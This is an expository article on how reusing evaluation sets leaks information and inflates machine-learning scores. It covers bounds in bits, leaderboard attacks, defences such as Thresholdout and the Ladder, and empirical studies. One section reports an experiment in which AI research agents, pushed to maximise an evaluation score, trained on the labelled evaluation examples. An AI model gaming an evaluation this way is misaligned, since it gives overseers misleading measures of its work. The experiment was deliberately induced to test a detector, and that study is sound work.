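Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who plots some data and counts the clusters. If the population really has three clusters, nearly every sample will show three, so the count has almost no entropy, even though the analyst has learned something important. They also consider an analyst who picks the biological marker that varies most between patients and reports its average. This choice depends heavily on the data. But when the measurements are normally distributed, a sample's variance is independent of its average, so the choice doesn't bias the reported number. Overfitting depends on how much the noise in the reported scores affects the choice.

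### From bits to a gap

Start with a model that the team fixed before anyone used the evaluation set. If the set has n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the model's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε:

Pr(gap > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance of a gap above 2 percentage points is at most about 1 in 3,000.

Now let the team search adaptively, with a transcript that fits into k bits. The search can end at no more than 2^k different models. It can overfit by more than ε only if at least one of those models happens to score that far above its true accuracy. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances, which statisticians call the union bound. Hence

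Pr(gap > ε) ≤ 2^k · exp(−2nε²)

If we want this chance to be at most β, we can solve for the gap:

ε = √((k · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n)

When k is large, the term with β hardly matters, and the limit on the gap is of order √(k/n). To halve that limit, a team needs four times as many examples or a quarter of the bits.

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general form of this. Suppose that, for every fixed transcript of earlier results, the chance that an analysis goes wrong in some way is at most β. If the analyst chooses the analysis after seeing k bits of earlier results, the chance is at most 2^k · β. The theorem holds for any data distribution and any definition of going wrong, so it also covers false discoveries in hypothesis tests.

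The limit is fairly close to the actual gap in the extreme case where a search reveals all n labels of a true-or-false test. Then k equals n, and the formula gives a maximum gap of about 59 points. If the labels are coin tosses, a model that has memorised them scores 100% on the test but has a true accuracy of 50%, so the actual gap is 50 points.

### A limit on the average gap

Counting possible transcripts treats them all as equally likely. Russo and Zou use mutual information instead, which is lower when the search nearly always ends in the same place. Let φ_i be the score of candidate i on the sample, μ_i its true accuracy, and K the index of the candidate that the search selects. Then

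|E[φ_K − μ_K]| ≤ σ · √(2 · I(K;φ))

where φ is the list of all the scores and I is in nats. The number σ describes how much a score varies from sample to sample. Large deviations must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For accuracy on n examples, σ = 1/(2√n) is always enough, and the limit becomes √(I/2n). A search that uses b bits has I = b · ln 2, which gives the union-bound formula again without the term for β.

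For each candidate, the proof compares the distribution of its score over all samples with the distribution over only the samples in which the search selects it. If the means of these distributions differ by Δ, the KL divergence between them is at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. The mutual information I is at least the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the search selects each candidate. The average of Δ², weighted the same way, is therefore at most 2σ²I, and the average of Δ is at most √(2σ²I).

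The bound is tight when an analyst reports the highest of m independent, normally distributed scores with the same true value, because the bias approaches σ√(2 ln m) as m grows. The bound can also be very loose. For example, an analyst might use one model's score as a random number to choose which of the other models to report. The choice then carries a lot of information about the scores, but the reported score has no bias if the other models' scores are independent of the one used to choose.

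Russo and Zou also derive a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of trials. It uses the *VC dimension* of a family of classifiers, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. With VC dimension d, the information is at most d · ln(ne/d) nats, provided n is at least d. If a team adjusts only the ten weights in a weighted vote of ten fixed models, the VC dimension is at most 10. On 10,000 examples, the ceiling is then 79 nats, or 114 bits, even if the team tries a million settings, and the average gap is at most 6.3 points.

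In an adaptive search, each answer adds to the total information by the mutual information between that answer and the true score on the sample, given everything the analyst has already seen. Russo and Zou suggest an information budget, in which the analyst decides in advance how much bias is tolerable and stops when the answers have used up the bits that bias allows. With 10,000 examples, an average bias of 1 point allows 2.9 bits, 2 points allow 11.5, and 5 points allow 72. An exact accuracy can reveal up to 13.3 bits, so in the worst case a single answer exceeds the budget for 2 points.

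### Why a low average can hide a rare failure

Mutual information is an average, so a low value does not rule out rare, large leaks. Suppose that a faulty evaluation server has a 1 in 10,000 chance, on each use, of printing all 10,000 labels of a true-or-false test, and otherwise prints nothing. If the labels are coin tosses, the server reveals 1 bit per use on average. But anyone who receives the labels can submit a perfect model, whereas the chance of a perfect score without them is 2^−10,000. A server that always gave one yes-or-no answer would also reveal 1 bit per use, but that answer could at most double the chance of a perfect score without the labels.

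Suppose a misleading result has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on fresh data. If the earlier analysis can be described in 10 bits, that chance rises to at most about 1 in 1,000. If we know only that the analysis revealed 10 bits of mutual information, the guarantee is much weaker. Smith's *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives a bound of 55% here. Dwork and colleagues note that the chance can be high, and their formula gives 25%.

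Dwork and colleagues therefore use *max-information*, the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which any result of the analysis can raise the probability of any dataset. With k bits of max-information, no event is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be on fresh data. The faulty server has a max-information of 10,000 bits, because the answer key raises the probability of one set of labels from 2^−10,000 to 1.

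Pure max-information is often too strict, because one very unlikely result can make it huge. The approximate version sets aside results with total probability β and counts them as possible failures. If β is 1 in 10,000, the server's approximate max-information is zero, but β includes the server's chance of failure.

Approximate max-information adds up over an adaptive search. If each of 20 steps has at most 5 bits and an exception of 0.001, whatever the earlier steps returned, the whole search has at most 100 bits and an exception of 0.02. Dwork and colleagues use this to let an analyst combine two kinds of step that each have limited approximate max-information. Some have short outputs, and others satisfy *differential privacy*, which requires that changing one example in the dataset changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor. Neither property implies the other, because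 a differentially private step can return a very long output, and a one-bit output can violate differential privacy by revealing one particular label.

Max-information suits worst cases but can mislead about ordinary ones. In Russo and Zou's example, an analyst reports the highest of 1,000 estimates. If all the true values are equal, the max-information of the choice is 10 bits. If one estimate has a higher true value and is chosen 99.9% of the time, the max-information rises to 19.9 bits, because each of the others is very unlikely to be chosen. The mutual information, however, drops from 10 bits to 0.02, and the bias almost disappears.

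### The majority-vote attack

Someone can get a score above a model's true accuracy by submitting many times, without looking at the questions. If an evaluation set has 10,000 true-or-false questions whose labels are fair coin tosses, every model has a true accuracy of 50%. Suppose an attacker submits 400 random lists of answers. Their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the best list scores about 51.5%.

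The attacker can do much better by using all the scores. The attacker first swaps every answer in any list that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The 400 lists then have an average score of 50.4%. Next, the attacker makes a new list by taking a majority vote of the 400 lists on each question. On average, the right answer gets about 3.2 more votes than the wrong one, while chance moves the difference by about 20 votes in either direction. The majority is therefore right on about 56% of the questions, although the new list's true accuracy is still 50%.

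Choosing the best list takes log2 400 = 8.6 bits. The vote uses one bit from each score, namely whether it was above half, which makes 400 bits. The limits for 10,000 examples hold in both cases:

| Model | Bits used | Gap in points | Limit on the average gap | Limit that holds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 400 lists | 8.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote of 400 lists | 400 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

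As long as the number of submissions is small compared with n, the vote's gap is about 0.32 · √(k/n), a little over half the general limit of 0.59 · √(k/n). So nobody could lower the general limit by more than a factor of about 1.8 without making assumptions about the search or the data.

The attack needs very little adaptivity, because the attacker can write all 400 lists in advance and only the last submission depends on earlier scores. According to Smith, the largest error among T scores is on the order of √(log T/n) if the analyst fixes all the queries in advance. With adaptive queries, this error can grow like √(T/n).

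Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran the attack on a set of 1,000 labels. The score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The arithmetic above predicts 79%.

An honest analyst can make nearly the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-toss label. The analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in both. The analyst then builds a classifier that takes a vote among the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier's accuracy on the holdout averaged more than 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the same holdout to select the attributes and to score the final classifier.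 Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also have used the same data for both purposes.

Scores with many decimal places can be even worse. Smith describes an analyst who can overfit with only two queries. The analyst first asks for the average of a function designed so that the last digits of the answer encode the whole dataset. After decoding them, the analyst asks how often an example belongs to the decoded list. The answer is 100% on the dataset and close to zero on the population. A single accuracy score can't leak this much, but an average loss with unlimited precision could.

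### Defences that reveal less

The simplest defence is to use new examples each time. If a team knows it will make 400 queries, it can split its 10,000 examples into 400 groups of 25 and use each group once. Each score then comes from examples that played no part in earlier choices. But accuracy measured on 25 coin-toss labels has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the scores would be too noisy to compare similar models.

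Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the holdout only through Thresholdout. For each query, the procedure compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, Thresholdout returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering queries.

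Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst overfits the training set only a limited number of times. In the simulation with 10,000 random attributes, it kept the classifier from overfitting to the holdout. In a second simulation, where 20 of the attributes were correlated with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The proof requires far more data than the simulations used. Suppose we want 1,000 answers to be within 10 points of the truth, with 95% probability and a budget of ten cases of overfitting. With the theorem's constants, this requires about 17 million holdout examples. In their simulations, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold and noise lower than the proof requires, and they say they did not intend the theoretical values for direct use.

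SparseValidate, the companion procedure to Thresholdout, has a simpler guarantee. It answers each query with yes or no, where a yes usually means that a result failed to hold up. Because it stops after a fixed number of yeses, the list of possible transcripts is short, and the union bound applies to it directly. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 queries and a tolerance of 10 points, the proof allows 14 failures. SparseValidate also accepts a wider range of queries than Thresholdout, such as whether a statistical model fitted to the holdout differs much from one fitted to the training set. But the analyst learns only that a result failed and doesn't get a corrected figure.

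*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same idea to machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its algorithm shows a team a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the team's previous best by at least that step. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. With a step of 10 points, the majority-vote attack fails because the first random list gets a score of 50% and no later list comes near 60%, so the attacker never finds out which lists to swap.

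The proof counts the bits needed to record what the leaderboard reveals. As with Bertran and colleagues' research agents, only the improvements need to be recorded, but here each one has a rounded score as well as a position in the sequence of submissions. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a step of 0.1 allows at most 11 improvements. Blum and Hardt's encoding then takes 168 bits for 400 submissions and 303 bits for a million. If the leaderboard instead revealed whether each submission scored above 0.5, the record would take one bit per submission, or 400 bits and a million bits.

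A smaller step gives more precise scores but allows more improvements, and so more bits. The best step size gives an error of order (log T/n)^(1/3) for T submissions and n examples. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of (log T/n)^(1/2), even if the participants fix all their submissions in advance. The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small sets. With 10,000 examples, 400 submissions and a step of 10 points, the displayed score is guaranteed only to be within about 18 points of the best true accuracy so far. With a million submissions, the bound is about 20 points, so the Ladder's main advantage is that extra submissions weaken the guarantee very little.

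Zheng points out that this guarantee depends on how many accounts each participant has. With M accounts each, the error is of order (M · log T/n)^(1/3). Someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the Ladder for each rank instead of each team, which doesn't rely on participants being honest about their accounts. They also offer a version that needs no choice of step size, but Zheng shows how to game it. The attacker first submits a list of half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission.

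A leaderboard that hides scores and shows only exact ranks isn't safe either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts. One submits a random list of answers, and the other submits the same list with one answer changed. The ranks show which list is better. The attacker then changes another answer in the better list and submits the result from the lower-ranked account. If the change was right, that account moves ahead. The attacker can get every label by repeating this for each question. Rounding stops this because two lists that differ by one answer usually share a rank.

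### Adding noise to every score

A team that wants a score for every model can add random noise to each score. Russo and Zou calculate that when the score and the noise both follow normal distributions, one noisy score carries at most ½ · ln(1 + σ²/ω²) nats, where σ² is the variance of the score from sample to sample and ω² is the variance of the noise.

In the attack with 10,000 labels and 400 submissions, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, each answer carries at most 0.035 bits instead of the full bit the attacker used before, and 400 answers carry at most 14 bits. With this noise, the attacker often swaps the wrong lists, and the majority vote scores about 51.4% instead of 56%. The limit for 14 bits is a gap of 2.2 points.

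Noise prevents honest users from telling apart two models that differ by a point. They can repeat a query and average the answers, but each repetition reveals more information about the evaluation set. Russo and Zou balance the error from noise against the error from reuse by slowly increasing the noise as the search goes on. The error after T queries is then of order T^(1/4)/√n, whereas without noise it can reach the order of √(T/n). For a given level of error, the number of queries a search can make is therefore proportional to n² with noise and to n without it.

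The team can also add noise to the final choice by drawing a candidate at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, instead of always keeping the highest scorer. A small change in the scores then changes the probabilities only slightly. In Russo and Zou's simulation, with 1,000 real effects among 100,000 false ones, this greatly reduced the bias of the selected results. It found the real effects about as often as taking the highest scores did when those effects were strong, but missed more of them when they were of medium strength.

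### Limits on any defence

Moritz Hardt, Jonathan Ullman and Thomas Steinke proved that, in the worst case, no defence with a practical running time can keep the errors small for many more than n² adaptive queries. In Smith's survey of their results, the worst case is an analyst who knows the true population and chooses queries to make the defence fail. The proof, like most of cryptography, assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

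Without the restriction on running time, an algorithm can answer far more queries. Smith describes one whose error grows only with the cube root of log T, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible examples. If each example is a text of 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 possible examples, and no computer could finish the calculation.

Smith also gives a lower limit on the error of any algorithm that answers T queries on n examples, if the range of possible examples is large enough. The limit is of order √T/n, while the error from added noise is of order T^(1/4)/√n. For 10,000 queries on 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the limit is 1 percentage point and the error from added noise is 10. If the answers must also stay close to the actual averages in the dataset, the limit rises to match the error from added noise. In 2017, Smith described closing the remaining gap as an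 open problem.

The Ladder avoids the hardness results because it doesn't estimate the accuracy of every submission. It only has to estimate the accuracy of the best one so far, which is enough to run a competition but less useful to a team that wants to know how much worse each failed setting was.

For a set of 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million queries, far more than a team makes when it tunes hyperparameters by hand. The square-root law is more likely to apply to such a team, and under it a few hundred well-used bits are enough to change a score by several points.

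## How much leakage is seen in practice?

Even after a decade of reuse, scores on some evaluation sets overstate accuracy on new data far less than the worst case allows. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the guarantees for an adaptive search become vacuous once as many models have been tested as there are examples. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, probably passed that point long ago. Most researchers score their models on the same 50,000 of its images, and tens of thousands of papers have used the dataset, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021).

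### New images for old benchmarks

The most direct way to measure evaluation overfitting is to score existing models on newly collected examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. They took new images from the original sources and had people label them under the original instructions, which yielded 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model tested did worse on the new images.

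| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (oldest method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because it rarely moves a score on 10,000 images by more than a point. Either the models had overfitted to the old images, or the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. Overfitting should have the opposite effect, because newer models come out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. When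 Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of the new ImageNet images, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

This comparison could still miss some overfitting. If better models also cope better with hard images, that could hide a growing overfitting gap. But Arora and Zhang note that models from before ImageNet existed suffer a comparable drop, and those models can't have overfitted to it. Harder images therefore probably explain most of the drop.

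### Kaggle's two scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides cleaner evidence because it splits each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Entrants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. Evaluation overfitting should therefore make public scores better than private ones.

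*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of overfitting across all submissions. The results were less clear for the highest-scoring submissions, but any effect there was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

One of the competitions they took as typical asked entrants to predict voting outcomes. It drew 35,247 submissions, although its test set had only 696 public examples and 696 private ones. If each example had two possible labels, an entrant who changed one prediction at a time could have learned every public label within about 1,400 submissions.

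A few competitions showed large gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues could explain most of them. In one, the organisers recorded brain activity from seven people and divided the test set by person, so the public and private parts differed systematically. Others had very small test sets, such as one with 400 public and 100 private examples.

These results contradict *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), in which Dwork and her colleagues called Kaggle competitions clear evidence that reusing held-out data leads to overfitting. They said that comparing public and private scores frequently reveals a significant amount of overfitting. Part of the disagreement may come from looking at ranks. Kaggle users often discuss how far teams move when the private ranking comes out, but Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences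 can reorder them without any overfitting.

### Similar models and many classes

If two models make the same mistakes, an evaluation set that happens to be easy for one is also easy for the other. A team that tests many similar models therefore has fewer chances of a lucky score than the number of models suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the mistakes of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if they had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

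Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models a team could test on 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score was within one point of its true value. The ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models, and a bound that uses the similarity between pairs of models allows about four times as many. The number rose to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and the models make independent mistakes on the rest.

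These gains are small when measured in bits. The ordinary bound allows a search to choose among about 2^18 models, which is 18 bits. Allowing four times as many models adds 2 bits, and the stronger assumption brings the total to 26.6 bits. An adaptive search can exceed that with 27 unpredictable yes-or-no answers. The models that automated searches try are even more alike. In a search over network designs for CIFAR-10, 20 randomly chosen models had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and pairs of them agreed in 97.5% of cases, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Accounting for this similarity allowed about ten times as many models, or 3.3 more bits.

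*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when there are more classes. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a true-or-false question, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000 classes. Arora and Zhang object that the analysis rests on an unnatural data distribution, so it is unclear how much having many classes protects a real benchmark such as ImageNet.

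### A referee who slept through the benchmark

Arora and Zhang try to estimate how much information from its evaluation set could have entered a published model. They imagine a referee who must reproduce the model's result from a description. The referee knows everything humanity knew when the evaluation set was created but, like Rip van Winkle, nothing discovered since. The model's description length is the smallest number of bits that would let this referee reproduce the result. The referee has the training data but has learned nothing from the evaluation set, so the union bound applies to whatever the referee builds from the description.

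A line such as "train with momentum 0.9" adds few bits to the description, because researchers understood momentum (a way of smoothing successive training steps) long before ImageNet. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, adds more. It was published after the evaluation set existed and may have become popular because it raised scores on sets like that one, so the description must spell it out.

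Arora and Zhang describe the formula as a graph with 12 nodes and 12 arrows. Each arrow takes 5 bits, of which 4 identify a node and 1 can mark the order of two inputs. Labelling the nodes takes another 33 bits, so the whole formula takes a little under 100 bits. The sequence of layers in ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, takes 86 bits to describe.

The parts written in English are counted at either 1 bit per character, which is close to estimates of how predictable English is, or 10 bits per word. The second figure assumes a controlled vocabulary of at most 875 words, like that of aircraft manuals.

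The total also depends on whether the referee already knows AlexNet, the 2012 network from which later models inherited much of their training procedure. Its designers developed it on data from the 2010 ImageNet contest and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began. If this makes the design independent of the evaluation set, the description can leave it out.

| Model | Bits if the referee knows AlexNet | Bits if not | Error on the evaluation set | Upper limit on true error |
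|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 426 to 556 | 729 to 1,032 | 4.49% | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 362 to 454 | 741 to 980 | 5.29% | 8.08% to 10.35% |

An error here means the right class was not among the model's top five predictions. The limits hold with 95% probability. They are tighter than those from the general formula because the score of a model that is rarely wrong varies less from sample to sample. For 1,032 bits and 50,000 images, the general formula limits the gap to about 8.5 percentage points, while Arora and Zhang's limit is 5.

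These counts can greatly overstate how much information came from the evaluation set. For example, the description would include all the bits needed to specify batch normalisation even if someone had invented it by pure reasoning. The totals also vary by a factor of more than two depending on the counting rules, but the highest is only about 1,000 bits, far fewer than it would take to list millions of parameters.

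The short description is enough only because the referee doesn't have to recreate the original parameters. The referee starts from new random numbers, and Arora and Zhang suggest that a method should count as reproducible if it succeeds for at least half of all random starts. If a team had needed the best of 1,000 random seeds to reach its score, the description would have to include the seed, which would add about 10 bits.

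### Passing a strategy on in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues test directly whether successful research strategies have short descriptions. They use AI agents because an agent, unlike a human researcher, can be restarted without what it learned in earlier work. They ask how much information about the evaluation set ends up in an agent's final strategy, whereas benchmarks such as MLE-bench, which gives agents 75 tasks based on Kaggle competitions, mainly measure how capable the agents are.

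The experiment uses three agents, all running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. The *explorer* edits a training program, trains a model, submits it for a score on the evaluation set, and repeats this up to several hundred times. Its workspace doesn't contain the evaluation examples. The *compressor* reads the record of the search and writes a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The *reproducer* gets this prompt and the training data, writes its own program and trains a model. It has no access to the explorer's code or the evaluation set, and it isn't allowed to search over seeds or settings.

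They ran this on eight tasks. Two used tables of data, one of them census records and the other synthetic gene measurements. The other six were:

- judging the sentiment of sentences
- classifying images from CIFAR-10
- classifying images from ImageNet
- training an image generator
- predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer
- training a language model on Wikipedia text

The compressed prompts look like a researcher's private shorthand. One for CIFAR-10 lists a standard network type, its layer widths, the learning rate, the batch size, and a note that no data augmentation is needed.

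Bertran and colleagues saved a checkpoint each time the explorer set a new best score, for a total of 41 over the eight tasks. The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score on 38 of them. The result was the same for 32 and 64 tokens. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

In a separate test with a language model, the explorer made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Given a 16-token prompt, five reproducers matched the explorer's performance on fresh text. When the prompt was cut to 8 tokens, it no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the network, and performance fell sharply.

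With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log2 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so 32 tokens carry at most about 530 bits. This is close to the lower of Arora and Zhang's totals, but their reader, Rip van Winkle, knows nothing discovered after the evaluation set appeared. The reader here, Claude Opus, was trained on much of what researchers have since written about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so one token can stand for a technique that became popular because it did well on them. The 530 bits therefore don't include what researchers had already learned from these benchmarks.

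The figure of 38 out of 41 is also less impressive than it looks, because a 5% margin is wide on some tasks. Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers a blank prompt on six of the tasks to see how well they would do without help. On the sentiment task, these reproducers averaged 91.1% on fresh examples, while an explorer in another part of the study finished at 94.3% on the evaluation set. The blank-prompt score is within 5% of the explorer's, so it would probably have passed too. The same is true of the census task, where the blank prompt scored 79.2% and the explorer 81.9%.

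The gene task is more convincing because the blank prompt reached only 61.8%, while an explorer reached 74.9%. The prompts that passed must therefore have carried useful information.

The theorem covers only the reproducer's model, because the reproducer saw a short message while the explorer saw many scores. If the two models perform alike, the explorer's strategy probably has a short description, but the explorer's score still has no formal guarantee. Even the reproducer's guarantee is loose. For a 32-token message, Bertran and colleagues' formula allows a gap of about 20 points with 5,000 evaluation examples, as for CIFAR-10, and about 6 points with 50,000, as for the census data. They explain that the formula treats every 32-token string as equally likely, although the compressor produces a much narrower range of strings.

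### One bit of feedback at a time

Bertran and colleagues get much tighter guarantees when they restrict what the explorer sees. In their other experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the best so far, so at most the 23.7 bits counted earlier could enter the final model.

On all eight tasks, the explorers given this feedback did as well on fresh examples as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues, who ran each version three times per task, suggest that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. If so, the agents didn't need most of the 13 bits in an exact score.

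For the five classification tasks, they calculated intervals that contain the true accuracy of every improved model at once, with 95% probability.

| Task | Evaluation examples | Final accuracy | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| Gene measurements (synthetic) | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| Sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
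| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

For CIFAR-10, the general formula would give a margin of 4.7 points. The margin in the table is narrower because the model is right most of the time, which also narrows Arora and Zhang's limits. Scores on the evaluation set differed from scores on fresh examples by at most 1.9 points, well inside the margins. Some of the intervals for early and late models don't overlap, which shows that the agents made real progress.

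All of this assumes the agents learned about the evaluation set only through the channel under test. Some of these public datasets may have been in Claude Opus's training data. Bertran and colleagues think any such overlap had little effect, because the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and because the reproducers did badly when the prompt was too short.

Bertran and colleagues also point to the small gaps between evaluation scores and scores on fresh examples, but this evidence is weak. For most tasks, they made both sets of examples by splitting one public collection in half, so an agent that had memorised the collection would do well on both and show no gap. The synthetic gene data is much less exposed to this problem. They say that datasets collected after the model's training would give better evidence.

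### Agents that trained on the evaluation set

If short descriptions explain why agents rarely overfit, then a score that comes from overfitting should not survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues pushed the explorers to overfit by giving them the labeled evaluation examples and telling them that their sole objective was the highest possible evaluation score. On some tasks they also made the evaluation set much smaller or corrupted some labels. For CIFAR-10, they cut the evaluation set from 5,000 images to 200 and added 10% label noise.

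The explorers soon began to train on the evaluation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the evaluation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh examples. The compressor then wrote 128-token prompts. Bertran and colleagues flagged a checkpoint whenever the explorer's score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. They flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64 (about 9%).

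The test separates the two groups well, but it doesn't show that the stolen information was too long for the prompt. The labels of 200 images in ten classes take about 664 bits, and 128 tokens can hold up to about 2,100. A list of labels is useless to a reproducer that doesn't have the images. The test therefore detects agents that train on the evaluation set. Ordinary selection leaks information more subtly, by favouring settings that happen to suit the sample, and a few tokens of the prompt could specify such a setting. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse.

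### Small evaluation sets and unlucky choices

Hyperparameter searches on smaller datasets are less reassuring. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed published searches from seven earlier studies to look for *overtuning*, in which a search replaces its best setting so far with one that has a better evaluation score but does worse on new data. Overtuning is more serious than an inflated score because it leaves the team with a worse model than one it had already found. If every candidate's score is too high by the same amount, the team still picks the right one.

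Relative overtuning measures the loss as a fraction of what the search could have gained. Suppose the first setting has a true error of 15%, a later one reaches 12%, and the search settles on one with 13%. The search lost one of the three percentage points it could have gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.33. A value above 1 means the chosen setting is worse than the first one tried.

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. But about 10% of runs lost more than the entire possible gain, so the team would have done better to keep its first setting. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% lost more than the entire possible gain.

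These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which none of the settings that led the search at some point beat the first setting by at least 0.001, because the ratio is unstable when the possible gain is close to zero. Severe cases make up about 6% of all runs by this measure. The true share of harmful searches could be higher, because the excluded runs include any search that started with its best setting and then moved away from it.

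The searches in this analysis were non-adaptive, drawing settings at random or from a fixed grid, so a search over 1,000 settings could pass at most 10 bits from the evaluation set to its final choice. A few bits can thus be enough to pick the wrong setting when the evaluation set is small and the candidates perform similarly.

Adaptive searches may overfit more than random search, although studies disagree about whether overfitting grows with the number of trials. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment by Schröder and colleagues that compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets. The Bayesian searches had a larger gap between evaluation and test scores, and the gap grew with the number of trials, but their final models were slightly better on the test data. An earlier study of 17 datasets found that such gaps were common with 1,000 examples or fewer, but found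 no significant link to the number of trials.

A public leaderboard can also leave out how many candidates a developer tried. Suppose a company privately scores 30 variants of a model on 1,000 questions and publishes only the best result. The choice carries at most log2 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. If all 30 have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently, the published score will be about 2.6 points too high on average. If any two of them agree on 97.5% of the questions, as in Mania and colleagues' architecture search, the excess falls to about 0.7 points. Either excess could be enough to overtake a rival that submitted one model, and readers can't correct for it unless they know how many variants the company scored.

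## What human information does the count leave out?

Selection bits measure only the choice among candidates, so they leave out any human information the candidates already contained. This would be true even if a company published the number of variants it had scored. One way to see how much information that can be is to treat everything people have written, solved or preferred as the source.

### Who wrote the list

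People usually rely on experience to decide which settings are worth trying. Suppose a newcomer would search for a learning rate across ten orders of magnitude, while an experienced engineer would search only one. If each order seemed equally likely beforehand, the engineer's restriction contributes log2 10 = 3.3 bits. Narrowing ten settings this way contributes 33 bits. If the engineer then tries 100 combinations within the narrow range, choosing among them adds at most 6.6 bits. A count based on the search log includes only these 6.6 bits and omits the 33 from experience.

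The list contains at most 33 bits of information about people. An engineer who learned the right range by tuning chatbots may pass on more information about human text than one who learned it by training chess programs, who passes on little or none.

The same applies to synthetic data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates training sequences from grids of cells that all update by the same rule, based on their neighbours. For each sequence, a new small neural network with random weights supplies the rule. In a stage called pre-pretraining, a language model learns to predict these sequences before its ordinary training on human text. The grid has 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states each, and a filter removes any sequence that the compression program gzip can shrink to half its size or less.

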